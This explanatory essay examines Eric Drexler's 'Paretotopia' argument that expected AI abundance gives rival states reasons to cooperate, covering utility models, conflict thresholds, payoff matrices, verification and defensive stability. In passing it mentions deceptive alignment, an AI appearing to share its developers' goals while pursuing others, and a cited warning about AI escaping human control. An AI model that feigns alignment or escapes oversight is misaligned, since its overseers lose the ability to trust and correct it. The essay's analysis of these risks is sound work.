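# Paretotopia: Eric Drexler's case that AI abundance favours cooperation over conflict

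## Where the idea comes from and the concepts it uses

Paretotopian goal alignment is an argument about how rival powers might behave if they expected advanced artificial intelligence to make the world much richer. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed it, holds that if AI could multiply the world's resources perhaps a thousandfold, each rival would gain far more from reaching that future safely than from fighting over how to divide it. He argues that the interests of rivals who understood this in advance would converge, even though they would still compete for shares. The name combines "utopia" with the surname of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, by whose test a change is a social improvement only if no one loses by it.

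### Drexler and the order of his texts

Drexler came to AI from molecular engineering. According to his biography, *About the Author*, he published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, did doctoral research at MIT that became the book *Nanosystems*, and then led a nanotechnology roadmap for the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. He later became a Senior Research Fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied humanity's long-term prospects. He now holds the same title at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, where he works on the geopolitics of advanced AI.

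The idea seems to appear first in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk that Drexler (2018) gave at the 2018 London meeting of EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He drew graphs of the "stuff" that two parties hold and gave the name "Paretotopia" to the region where all parties see very large gains. He wanted policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. His engineering background shows in the scale of growth he considers realistic, which includes production close to the limits of physics. For policy discussion he used milder assumptions, such as widespread automation and very cheap solar power, instead of asking listeners to believe in growth on that scale. He argued that these milder assumptions raise many of the same issues.

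In a companion talk at the same conference, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) presented his account of what advanced AI will look like. Asked whether a state could use AI to take over the world, he said that much higher productive capacity, if distributed well, could yield a world attractive to nearly everyone. The transcript refers readers to his talk on Paretotopia for more.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019, FHI Technical Report 2019-1), the long version of the companion talk, came out the following year. It gathers documents that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, the same period in which he gave the talks. The report contributes a theory of AI to Paretotopia, but the argument about abundance and the theory of incentives have to come from the talk and the later essays. None of the report's forty sections is about how rivals divide resources.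 Drexler mentions Pareto in passing, for instance when he remarks that rational agents can interact and still miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. The most relevant section is about whether the world could remain stable alongside hostile superintelligent systems. There Drexler writes that civilisation could mobilise "literally astronomical" resources for security, but he leaves open how the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might be aligned.

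Those essays belong to Drexler's *AI Prospects*, an online series that was running by June 2024. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, published on 13 August 2024, shares its title with the 2018 talk. It sets out the resource argument in writing and adds qualifications that the talk lacks. Two essays from May 2025, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* and *Coercive Cooperation*, discuss strategy. In January 2026 Drexler published *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of twenty-seven articles that gives the thousandfold argument only one paragraph and a footnote. Drexler says that the AI model Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, and that he then steered the revisions and edited the result. The 2024 essay is therefore the better guide to the exact form of the resource argument.

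### AI as a pool of services

Drexler was responding to writing on AI risk, much of which described a single superintelligent agent with its own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, his colleague at FHI, had examined that prospect at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). If AI develops that way, the AI is the most important party to any bargain about the future, and agreements among governments matter much less.

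Drexler starts from the fact that research and development produces AI systems, which then perform tasks for someone. He calls such a task a service, and in the companion talk he adds that it uses bounded time and bounded resources. His standard example is machine translation, in which a system takes in a string of text and returns another. The system would translate better if it knew a great deal of history, chemistry and human psychology, perhaps more than any person knows. Even with that knowledge and ability, it would still have a narrow task and no plans for the world.

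Many narrow services could together amount to general intelligence if they included the work of building AI. If AI can come to automate any human task, it can come to automate AI research and development, which is made up of human tasks. Drexler lists some of them in the 2019 report: interpreting what people ask for, suggesting implementations, testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. Each can become a service. A person who needs a capability that does not yet exist can then commission it, so the services together can meet any demand even if no single system can. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a growing range of bounded services that includes the service of developing new ones. AI would still improve AI, and quickly, but it would do so by improving a shared technology base, so no single system would have to rewrite itself.

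In this scheme, agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals, are products, such as self-driving cars. For Paretotopia, the question is who sets the larger goals. The report argues that competition will lead rivals to hand control to machines where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance or high-speed trading. Strategy unfolds more slowly, and an AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options. Leaders therefore lose little by making the final choice themselves, and they have a strong reason to do so because they want to keep their power. In the companion talk, Drexler imagines a military commander who states how much harm to civilians and to international opinion he would accept for a given effect on the enemy, and who then receives a set of plans to choose from.

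On this view, people direct AI, so the harder questions, according to the report's preface, are about what humans will choose to do with their new capabilities. The parties in Drexler's argument are therefore states, firms and groups of people. The 2026 *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", and uses the term "implementation capacity" for the ability this resource provides to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale.

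This premise matters because AI systems with ends of their own would be additional claimants on the future, possibly the strongest ones, and a settlement that satisfied the American and Chinese governments and the world's billionaires would leave them out. Drexler concedes in the report that comprehensive services would make it easier to build risky autonomous agents, and that people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it. He hopes that powerful advisory and security services will exist first. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also counts deceptive alignment (an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others) among the real risks, though it classes these as problems of engineering and governance that do not follow from capability itself.

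Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who admires Drexler's work, published a reader's guide to it in 2026, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He finds that Drexler says little about some topics, including when people would want agents even though powerful non-agentic systems were available. This looks like a gap. The report explains why leaders would keep strategic choices for themselves, but it doesn't show that every rival will limit its AI systems to bounded tasks. The argument is therefore best read as conditional on the parties being human.

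### The vocabulary of the argument

The remaining concepts come from economics and the study of international relations, and Drexler mostly uses them in their ordinary senses.

A division is zero-sum when one party's gain equals the other's loss. If two states split an oil field and one raises its share from 50 to 60 per cent, the other's share falls from 50 to 40. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* writes this as Q<sub>A</sub> + Q<sub>B</sub> = 1, where Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> are the holdings of actors A and B and the total is fixed.

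A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. For example, two farmers might trade spare grain for spare milk without harming anyone else. When a fixed total of resources is already fully divided, no redistribution can be a Pareto improvement in resources, because whatever one side gains, the other loses. If the total grows, one side can receive more without the other receiving less.

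Whether a party is better off, and by how much, depends on what resources are worth to it. Economists call this worth utility. Two assumptions about it matter here:

- **Linear utility** treats each added unit of resources as worth as much as the last. Going from $100 million to $200 million is then worth a thousand times as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000.
- **Logarithmic utility** treats each doubling as worth the same, however much one already has. In symbols, U = log Q. The two moves above are then worth exactly the same, since each is one doubling.

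The case for the logarithmic form is that an extra dollar usually means less to someone who already has many. Suppose A and B each hold half of a fixed total, and A takes half of B's share, leaving a split of 75 to 25. B has lost one doubling, while A has gained only about 0.6 of a doubling. The division is still zero-sum in resources, but B has lost more utility than A has gained. As the essay points out, this does not reconcile them, since each still does better only when the other does worse. Drexler said in the 2018 talk that he adopted the logarithmic scale for illustration. It plausibly describes how people value money for their own consumption, but it is much less obvious that it describes how a general staff values military resources.

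Positional goods, such as rank or power over others, do not become more plentiful as the world grows richer, because their value depends on having more than someone else. Only one state can have the strongest navy, however many ships all of them build. The essay accepts that growth can soften contests over status "to some degree", because the rich can stay proportionally richer while everyone lives well. It does not claim this for power over others, which it calls problematic and links to security.

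That question is known as the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel threatened and arm in turn. For example, a government might move tanks to its border to deter an invasion, and its neighbour might order tanks of its own because it can't tell this from preparation for an attack. An arms race can follow even if neither wants the other's territory, so abundance alone would not end it. Drexler proposes to solve this through defensive stability (each side can protect itself without being able to threaten the others) and structured transparency (arrangements that reveal agreed facts, such as the limits of a weapon system, while keeping other information secret).

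### From a Pareto improvement to a Paretotopian outcome

Read strictly, Pareto's criterion would reject a reform that enriched eight billion people and cost one person a dollar. Hardly any change on the scale of a technological revolution could meet it. Drexler quotes the strict definition in a note to the 2024 essay but works with a looser one. In the talk, he spoke of futures that "more or less everyone" would prefer. In the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a Paretotopian outcome is one where "(almost) everyone" is better off and "(almost) no one" is worse off, compared with the current state of the world. He does not say how many losers "almost" allows, or how badly they may fare. His standard is otherwise more demanding than Pareto's, because the future must be one that people can actually reach and that a wide range of actors would strongly prefer, so a trivial gain would not be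 enough.

A very unequal future can pass even the strict Pareto test, because the test compares each party only with its own past. Suppose A holds 90 units today and B holds 10, and the total later grows tenfold, with 980 units going to A and 20 to B. B's share has dropped from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but B is twice as rich as before. Adding "almost" to the test also allows some people to end up worse off than they were.

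In Drexler's Paretotopia, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. He told the audience that he was serious. In the companion talk, he says billionaires should keep their relative position because they might otherwise oppose the plan, which is meant to avoid serious opposition. The test of a Paretotopian outcome is therefore whether powerful and weak parties might all accept it, not whether it is just. Drexler recognises that people object to the wealth of others partly because the wealthy tend to use it at their expense, so he also takes on the harder task of reducing oppression while preserving relative status. A party that became twice as rich but also became subject to another could reasonably deny being better off.

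Drexler's claim is limited to resources and the incentives they create. In a note, he concedes that great technological change will bring deep disruption whatever happens, and calls it a moot point in practice whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present. Even for the narrower claim, a comparison with today is not enough, because rivals choose among possible futures. A state that believes it could seize 90 per cent of a much larger world may see an equal split as a sacrifice, although the split would leave it far richer than it is now. To show that such a state should accept the split anyway, Drexler needs to argue that the extra share would be worth little to it and that trying to take it would be very risky.

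## Drexler's argument that a much larger total weakens the motive to fight

Drexler makes his case with a few diagrams, which appear in much the same order in the 2018 talk and the 2024 essay. One axis shows party A's holdings and the other shows party B's. All the ways to divide a given total between them form a line, which moves outwards as the total grows. He draws the line for a fixed total, then for one 50 per cent larger and one a thousand times larger, and compares what A could gain at each size by taking far more than half.

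### The three totals

Suppose the total is 1 unit, and A and B start with half each. Logarithmic utility measures gains and losses in doublings, so a party that ends with Q units has gained log<sub>2</sub>(Q / 0.5). The table compares an even split with a grab in which A takes 90 per cent. These figures, and the success thresholds derived from them, are illustrative calculations on Drexler's model, since he argues mostly from the geometry.

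| Total | Each party's gain from an even split | A's gain with 90% | B's gain with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (fixed) | 0 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| 1.5 units | +0.58 | +1.43 | −1.74 |
| 1,000 units | +9.97 | +10.81 | +7.64 |

With a fixed total, A can gain only what B loses. A 50 per cent increase lets both gain, but Drexler concludes that strong incentives for greed remain. The grab would give A more than twice as many doublings as sharing would, and leave B with less than a third of what it had at the start. Even this increase would take about twelve years at 3.5 per cent a year, the rate the essay gives as typical of global growth.

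At 1,000 units, an even split makes each party a thousand times richer. If A takes 90 per cent instead, B still ends up 200 times richer than it began. Drexler points out in the talk that the larger total reverses which kind of grab is worse for B. At 1.5 units, B does better if A takes all of the growth and leaves B its original half unit than if A takes 90 per cent of the total. At 1,000 units, B does far better with 10 per cent of the total. To stay as rich as it was, B needs a third of the total at 1.5 units but only 0.05 per cent at 1,000. At the larger total, a very wide range of divisions leaves both parties far ahead.

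Going from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies A's holdings by 1.8, which is worth 0.85 doublings whether the total is 1 unit or 1,000. Growth shrinks this gain only relative to the gain from reaching the larger total, which is 0.58 doublings at 1.5 units and 9.97 at 1,000. The 2024 essay accurately describes the difference as "relatively small". *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states less precisely, in a footnote, that the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes under logarithmic utility, which is true only relative to the gain from growth. If A could take 90 per cent without any risk, it would have exactly as much reason to do so in the richer world as in the poorer one.

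### What a failed grab costs

Drexler therefore adds risk to the argument. Greed provokes conflict, and he says in the talk that once A takes this into account, its expected gain from trying to take everything is negative. Whether he is right depends on A's chance of success and on what happens if it fails.

Suppose a failed grab destroys the growth and leaves each side with its original half unit. At 1,000 units, A then chooses between a guaranteed gain of 9.97 doublings and a grab that gains 10.81 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. The grab is the better choice only if 10.81 × *p* is more than 9.97, which means a chance of success above 92 per cent. At 1.5 units the threshold is 41 per cent. At 1,000 units, even a state that was certain to beat its rival should hold back if the fight itself had more than about an 8 per cent chance of destroying the growth.

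If instead the growth survives the fight and the loser is left with 10 per cent, A stands to gain 0.85 doublings or lose 2.32, whatever the total. Its threshold is therefore 73 per cent at 1,000 units, at 1.5 units and even with no growth at all. That is still a high threshold, but it comes entirely from diminishing returns rather than abundance. Drexler's argument therefore depends on conflict endangering the growth itself. He makes this clearest in his 2026 restatement, where he weighs the difference between 50 and 90 per cent directly against the shared interest in not losing the growth.

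Destroying what the parties already own adds little to the deterrent when the prospective total is large. If a failed grab also halves both sides' original holdings, the threshold rises from 41 to 65 per cent at 1.5 units, but only from 92 to 93 per cent at 1,000 units, where nearly all of the deterrent is the future growth that the parties would forfeit. The exception is a war that leaves almost nothing. Drexler gives global destruction as an example of what conflict could lead to, and under logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad.

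The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a race in which shared danger has a similar effect. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop a technology, while safety measures improve at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and "pacing", in which a leader slows down to let safety catch up. A strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by abandoning it alone. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are in between.

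Suppose, in their model, that joint development at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and that safety advances at half that speed. Pacing then costs the firms about 5 percentage points of profit growth a year, so their pacing strategy works only if the effective yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least about 5 per cent.

The danger in this model comes from haste rather than attack, so the model is related to Drexler's case but does not match it. It strengthens his point in one respect, because the firms can find restraint worthwhile even though they value profits linearly. The middle range is less favourable to him, because the same stakes there can support either racing or restraint, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

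### How quickly returns diminish

The 92 per cent threshold depends on logarithmic utility. With linear utility, and if failure again returns both sides to the start, the threshold falls to 56 per cent at 1,000 units. A state with a 60 per cent chance of winning would then fight, even though it would lose a five-hundredfold or greater increase in wealth if it failed. A larger total would barely raise the threshold, which never exceeds 56 per cent under linear utility.

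Economists describe the curvature of utility with the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as a person grows richer. It is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The UK finance ministry's guidance on valuing future costs and benefits, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, uses 1.0 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that very rapid AI progress would raise, notes that US federal guidelines assume 1.4. Research on well-being gives broadly similar results. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites several studies in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income.

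| Assumption about utility (failure returns both sides to the start) | Chance of success needed at 1.5 units | Chance of success needed at 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (elasticity 0) | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic (elasticity 1) | 41% | 92% |
| More steeply curved (elasticity 1.5) | 47% | 99% |

For personal consumption, Drexler's assumption looks reasonable and perhaps cautious. With an elasticity above 1, the benefit of moving from a 50 to a 90 per cent share shrinks in absolute terms as the total grows, not only relative to the other gains. However, these estimates come from households, so they are weak evidence of how a government values territory or military strength, which is where critics object most strongly.

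### One large step, seen in advance

Drexler himself doubts the logarithmic function. In a note to the 2024 essay, he compares the two doublings that have equal value under it, from $100,000 to $200,000 and from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people who now receive $100,000 a year would care far more about the first. He infers that people judge gains relative to their current position, and that no function of wealth alone can represent this.

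The example alone does not establish that much. A fixed utility function with an elasticity of 1.5 would already make the second doubling worth only about a thirtieth of the first. But it would miss a change of viewpoint, because someone who had lived on $100 million for years might come to want $200 million quite badly. If Drexler is right about this, leaders looking ahead from today's world will see little difference between 50 and 90 per cent of a vast total, while leaders who have already grown rich may see a large one.

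This is why he insists that the choice must be, in effect, a single large step. In the talk, he says the new element is a decision horizon that spans the whole change. In the model, the horizon matters even with ordinary logarithmic utility. At 3.5 per cent a year, a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years. A government that looked only one year ahead, and expected to lose only that year's growth if a grab failed, would need less than a 6 per cent chance of success to justify trying. If the same expansion came as ten successive doublings, each decided separately, the threshold would be 54 per cent every time. It reaches 92 per cent only when the parties weigh the whole expansion at once.

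The expansion could count as a single step if it came so fast that leaders had to settle their policy before it began. A slower expansion could also count as one if the parties made a lasting agreement. But if either side could reopen the division halfway through, the parties would face a series of smaller decisions, each with a lower threshold.

The argument also requires states to foresee the gains. A state that put its chance of victory at 60 per cent would attack if it expected 1.5 units and hold back if it expected 1,000, so a government that underestimated AI could start a fight it would have avoided with a better forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes nearly the same argument as Drexler, with the same condition. It argues that leaders who foresaw the gains might care much more about a safe transition than about winning a slightly larger share.

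The timing of this knowledge also matters. While nobody knows who will lead, the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of post-superintelligence resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. On Drexler's model with 1,000 units, the guarantee is worth 8.64 doublings and the gamble about 2.2, if losing means staying at the starting point. If utility were linear, the two would be worth almost the same, so the preference for the guarantee comes from diminishing returns. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn likewise argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that uncertainty about who will develop advanced AI makes a scheme resembling insurance attractive to most parties, with the winner sharing some of its gains with everyone else.

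### Wants that growth can and cannot satisfy

The essay gives further reasons why interests might converge. Some wants can be fully satisfied, so extra resources lose value even faster than the logarithm implies. Information goods, such as software or the design of a medicine, can be used by everyone at once. As these goods make up more of what people value, a smaller share of it has to be divided.

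Bostrom and colleagues illustrate how much growth would make many ordinary wants cheap to meet. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person alive in 2018. They add that for an extremely rich state the important choice is between giving 0.1 per cent of its output and giving nothing, while the choice between 0.1 and 10 per cent might matter much less. Similarly, in Drexler's model, a 0.1 per cent share of 1,000 units would still leave B twice as rich as it was at the start.

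Drexler's argument is harder to apply to positional goods. His picture of billionaires with starships and poor people with orbital spacecraft is meant to show that everyone can live well while the old ranking survives. That may satisfy people who want to keep their place, but it offers nothing to a rival who wants to move up. Suppose A cares only about the ratio of its holdings to B's. An even split is then worth the same to A whether the total is 1,000 units or 1. A would lose nothing it valued if a grab failed and left the two sides equal, so any chance of success would be worth taking. If A gave equal weight to its own wealth and to its lead over B, both counted in doublings, the chance of success needed to justify a grab at 1,000 units would drop from 92 to 71 per cent.

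Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that power, too, has diminishing returns for most people, who would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. This seems right for most people, but those who decide whether states fight have often spent their careers seeking power and may not share that preference.

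He also treats competition for resources as only one cause of war. In another note to the essay, he traces war back to tribal struggles over land and says that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become partly independent causes. He expects the effects of competition for resources to persist indefinitely even if the competition itself vanished. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* therefore claims only that abundance can "blunt incentives for existential gambles", and says that this addresses motivation but leaves security unsolved.

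## How Drexler thinks rivals could move from competition to cooperation

Drexler admits that abundance gives rivals a motive to cooperate but does not make them secure. He notes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that a state's wealth is harmless to its rivals until the state uses it against them, so each side needs some assurance that the other can't or won't. He argues that AI could supply that assurance, and that the dangers of an arms race will eventually push governments to accept it.

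### Why no state can be sure of winning

Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that no state can justifiably be confident of winning. Experts disagree even about what present systems can do, new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and AI that speeds up AI research makes sudden leaps more likely. Rivals also hide their capabilities. In Volt Typhoon, Chinese teams had access to critical American infrastructure for years before the United States discovered it in 2023. Even a state with better AI might fail to turn it into military superiority, since new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war, as tanks and machine guns did in the First World War.

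In the thousandfold case, a grab made sense only if its chance of success was above 92 per cent, and Drexler in effect denies that any state could honestly claim such odds. But leaders can be confident without justification, and uncertainty deters only governments that accept they face it. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that Bismarck's quick victories led most European decision-makers before 1914 to expect that the next war would also bring few losses.

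A clear lead would also be dangerous. Drexler allows that one side might eventually pull so far ahead that both could see who would win. The side that thought it was losing, rightly or wrongly, would see a threat to its existence and might turn to nuclear weapons. One option he describes is a high-altitude nuclear explosion off the enemy's coast. Its electromagnetic pulse would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone, and a desperate government might gamble that its enemy would only reply in kind. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) similarly suggested that a nation close to having an irresistible surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way, so that its enemy does not strike first in desperation.

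Uncertainty supports Drexler's case for cooperation, but it also gives states a reason to arm. He concedes that when nobody can judge the military balance, building up forces to deter an attack is in practice indistinguishable from seeking superiority. Both sides may therefore continue an arms race even though they understand that it is a terrible gamble.

### The payoff matrix

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) represents the choice with a stylised matrix. Each side can cooperate by seeking defensive stability or try to dominate through offensive superiority. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

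| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Victory and cooperation are only 5 points apart, which reflects Drexler's argument about abundance. He admits in a note that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil.

Drexler says that states with mutual confidence, choosing rationally and with good information, would cooperate, but the figures as they stand do not support this. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by dominating. If B seeks domination, A gets −100 by cooperating, while joining the contest gives it at least some chance of 100. A therefore does better by seeking domination whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both do so with even odds, each gets 0 on average instead of the 95 it would get if both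 cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual confidence does not solve it, because a state that is sure its rival will cooperate can still gain by seeking domination. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing cheats, but nobody can punish a state that has won lasting domination.

Drexler thinks governments never seriously consider mutual cooperation because they believe defensive stability is technically impossible. In his view, they also refuse to be subordinate, so competing looks like the only realistic option. Jervis gives a historical example. A 1903 British army memorandum on railway building near the Persian–Afghan border compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but left out the possibility that neither would build. Drexler is probably right that such omissions matter. But on his figures, a government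 that did consider mutual cooperation would still find that it could do slightly better by cheating.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. Jervis uses a game of the same form, Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Both cooperation and mutual suspicion can sustain themselves in such a game.

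The case for that model rests on the danger of racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the United States races, it could lose, provoke a conflict that turns nuclear, or help create an AI that escapes human control. On Drexler's figures, a small danger would be enough to favour cooperation. If a victor still had more than a 2.5 per cent chance of ending at −100, and cooperation avoided that danger, victory would be worth less than 95. Drexler expects people to be able to steer advanced AI, so he puts more weight on defences that would prevent a one-sided win.

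We can work out their effect from his matrix. Suppose a state that tries to dominate a cooperating rival sometimes fails, and failure leaves both sides in a stand-off worth 0. The table shows how sure a state must be that its rival will cooperate before cooperating is its better choice.

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Confidence in the rival needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 100% | No level is enough |
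| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 10% | 11% |

Defences that defeated just one bid in ten would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But each side would still have to be almost certain that the other would cooperate, because a cooperator whose defences failed would lose everything. Jervis likewise judged that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Drexler's case therefore needs either defences that usually work or very good evidence about what the rival is doing.

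### How defence is meant to work

Jervis identifies two conditions that determine how severe a security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Defence has the advantage when holding territory is easier than taking it, so a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces by spending less than a dollar itself. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a neighbour that starts buying offensive weapons reveals its plans.

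When attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones, even peaceful states have reason to strike first. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this, largely because leaders misjudged the technology. The world is "doubly stable" when defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon can be told apart. Drexler claims advanced AI can move rivals from the most dangerous of these situations to the most stable.

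Drexler's argument does not depend on inventing an unbeatable defence. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, his essay on the late pivot, Drexler (2024) calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that the two sides deploy offence and defence on roughly the same scale. If stopping one missile takes three interceptors, and each costs as much as the missile, the attacker wins an unrestricted race between equal budgets. But if each state keeps to 1,000 missiles and automated factories let it build 10,000 interceptors, an attack fails. The defender's advantage then comes from cheap production and the limit on missiles, so each side must be able to check that the other is keeping to the limit.

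A state must also be able to check what the other side's systems can do. Jervis finds no simple line between offensive and defensive weapons, though interwar disarmament negotiators spent much time looking for one. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its advancing troops. In the nuclear case, a state that could shield its cities from retaliation would be freer to attack, which was one reason for agreements against anti-missile systems. A defensive build-up by one side alone could therefore frighten the other as much as new missiles would.

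Drexler proposes that rivals deploy defences together, using weapons with precise limits that each side can verify. Jervis regards immobility as the clearest mark of a purely defensive system, since a fort cannot occupy foreign land, and limits on range or movement could similarly mark a weapon as defensive. The naval agreements of the 1920s are a partial precedent. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The arrangement worked for a time but did not survive Japan's later decision to expand.

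### How rivals could check without exposing everything

States resist inspection because an inspector who can confirm a limit may also learn how to defeat the weapon. Structured transparency is meant to let inspectors confirm the limit without learning how to defeat the weapon. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes controls that negotiators could combine, such as giving inspectors a fixed number of queries, blocking questions outside an agreed subject, delaying the release of tactically useful information, or requiring several parties to approve sensitive access. The United States and the Soviet Union used simple versions of these controls when they allowed limited inspections of missile sites and let each other's satellites observe their silos.

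AI would extend this by searching secret data inside a sealed system and reporting only agreed findings. Such a system might examine a factory's records and sensor readings, then report to the rival state only whether the factory had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range. *Defense-favoured coordination* similarly proposes secure AI intermediaries that parties could trust with sensitive information without fear of wider disclosure.

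Both sides would have to trust the monitoring system. A government that suspects a hidden intruder in its networks will hesitate to hand over its secrets, and it will doubt any report that its rival could have altered. Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust among the unsolved challenges. He suggests that rivals could start with imperfect systems and gain confidence by opening the monitoring system's design and operation to inspection.

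This dependence on trustworthy machines helps to explain the order in which Drexler expects the necessary capabilities to arrive:

1. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already improving quickly at writing code and proving theorems.
2. Structured transparency follows, because it needs software that both sides can trust.
3. Enormous productive capacity takes longer, because manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or sensors.
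4. The ability to design, deploy and adapt new systems at scale depends on that productive capacity.
5. Overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems comes last, because it depends on all the others.

Drexler thinks faster progress could shorten this sequence without changing its order. The dependencies between the steps are plausible, and it would help rivals if verification arrived before mass production. But general manufacturing capacity would also arrive before the defences were finished, so factories could produce offensive weapons in the meantime.

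Drexler's forecasting record gives some reason for caution. In a discussion of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a commenter pointed to 1995 forecasts in which Drexler expected complete nanotechnology assemblers by 2026, along with a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. Cotton-Barratt replied that Drexler is better at reasoning about the shape of possible technologies than about dates. The sequence above is mainly a claim about shape, but a strategy that relies on changing course in time must still take some account of dates.

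### Pressure towards a shared interest

Even if defence became feasible, Drexler expects three obstacles to cooperation. One side may not know this, military institutions may remain organised around winning, and each government may fear that its rival will exploit any concession. He proposes "coercive cooperation", in which a state that sees the opportunity presses its rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. The pressure would come from ordinary diplomatic leverage and the growing risks of the race, and the rival could apply pressure in return.

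Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from Schelling. A party making a threat commits itself to something it would rather not do when the time comes, while a party giving a warning says what it would have good reason to do anyway. In Schelling's example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot him is a threat. Drexler contrasts a promise to defend one's homeland, which everyone believes, with a promise to launch a nuclear strike on behalf of an ally, which an enemy may doubt because carrying it out could be ruinous. A state pressing for mutual security could warn that an unrestrained arms race endangers both sides, without threatening punishment.

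This kind of pressure can work in a stag hunt, where two sides may be stuck in a contest neither wants and better information can help them get out of it. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival would still arm even if it understood its position perfectly. Coercive cooperation therefore requires a believable prospect of effective defence.

The warning may also sound like a threat, since the weapons of the state issuing it are part of the danger. Drexler adds that a rival that understands mutual security and still rejects it signals potential hostile intent, and that arming further against it would be a natural response. This inference is risky because the rival might just distrust the verification system, which is one of the obstacles Drexler lists. Jervis also notes that states often misread each other because they underestimate how threatening they look.

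### Competing now and changing course later

Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing today. In his "late pivot", they continue their present policies while analysts prepare plans for a rapid change of course. Leaders need not endorse these plans until they decide to use them. In his sketch of how this might happen, researchers study AI-enabled defences, and experts from rival countries discuss them in unofficial talks. As the race grows more dangerous, leaders lose faith in existing policy and turn to the prepared plans. The two sides then verify each other's forces and shift production towards defence, perhaps within years or even months.

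Moving to cooperation would keep much of the existing military establishment in work. Arms manufacturers would build defensive systems, intelligence agencies would help with verification, and technology developed during the race would still be used. This gives powerful institutions a reason not to block the change. Drexler also suggests that rivals start working together early on safety standards and verification methods, which would be useful even if the larger plan failed.

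Drexler wants rivals to move towards cooperation in steps that each reduce risk. Schelling similarly observes that parties can sometimes establish trust in a deal by dividing it into a series of smaller ones. However, the prospect of abundance motivates rivals to cooperate only if they consider the long term as a whole, and they could lose sight of it in a gradual transition.

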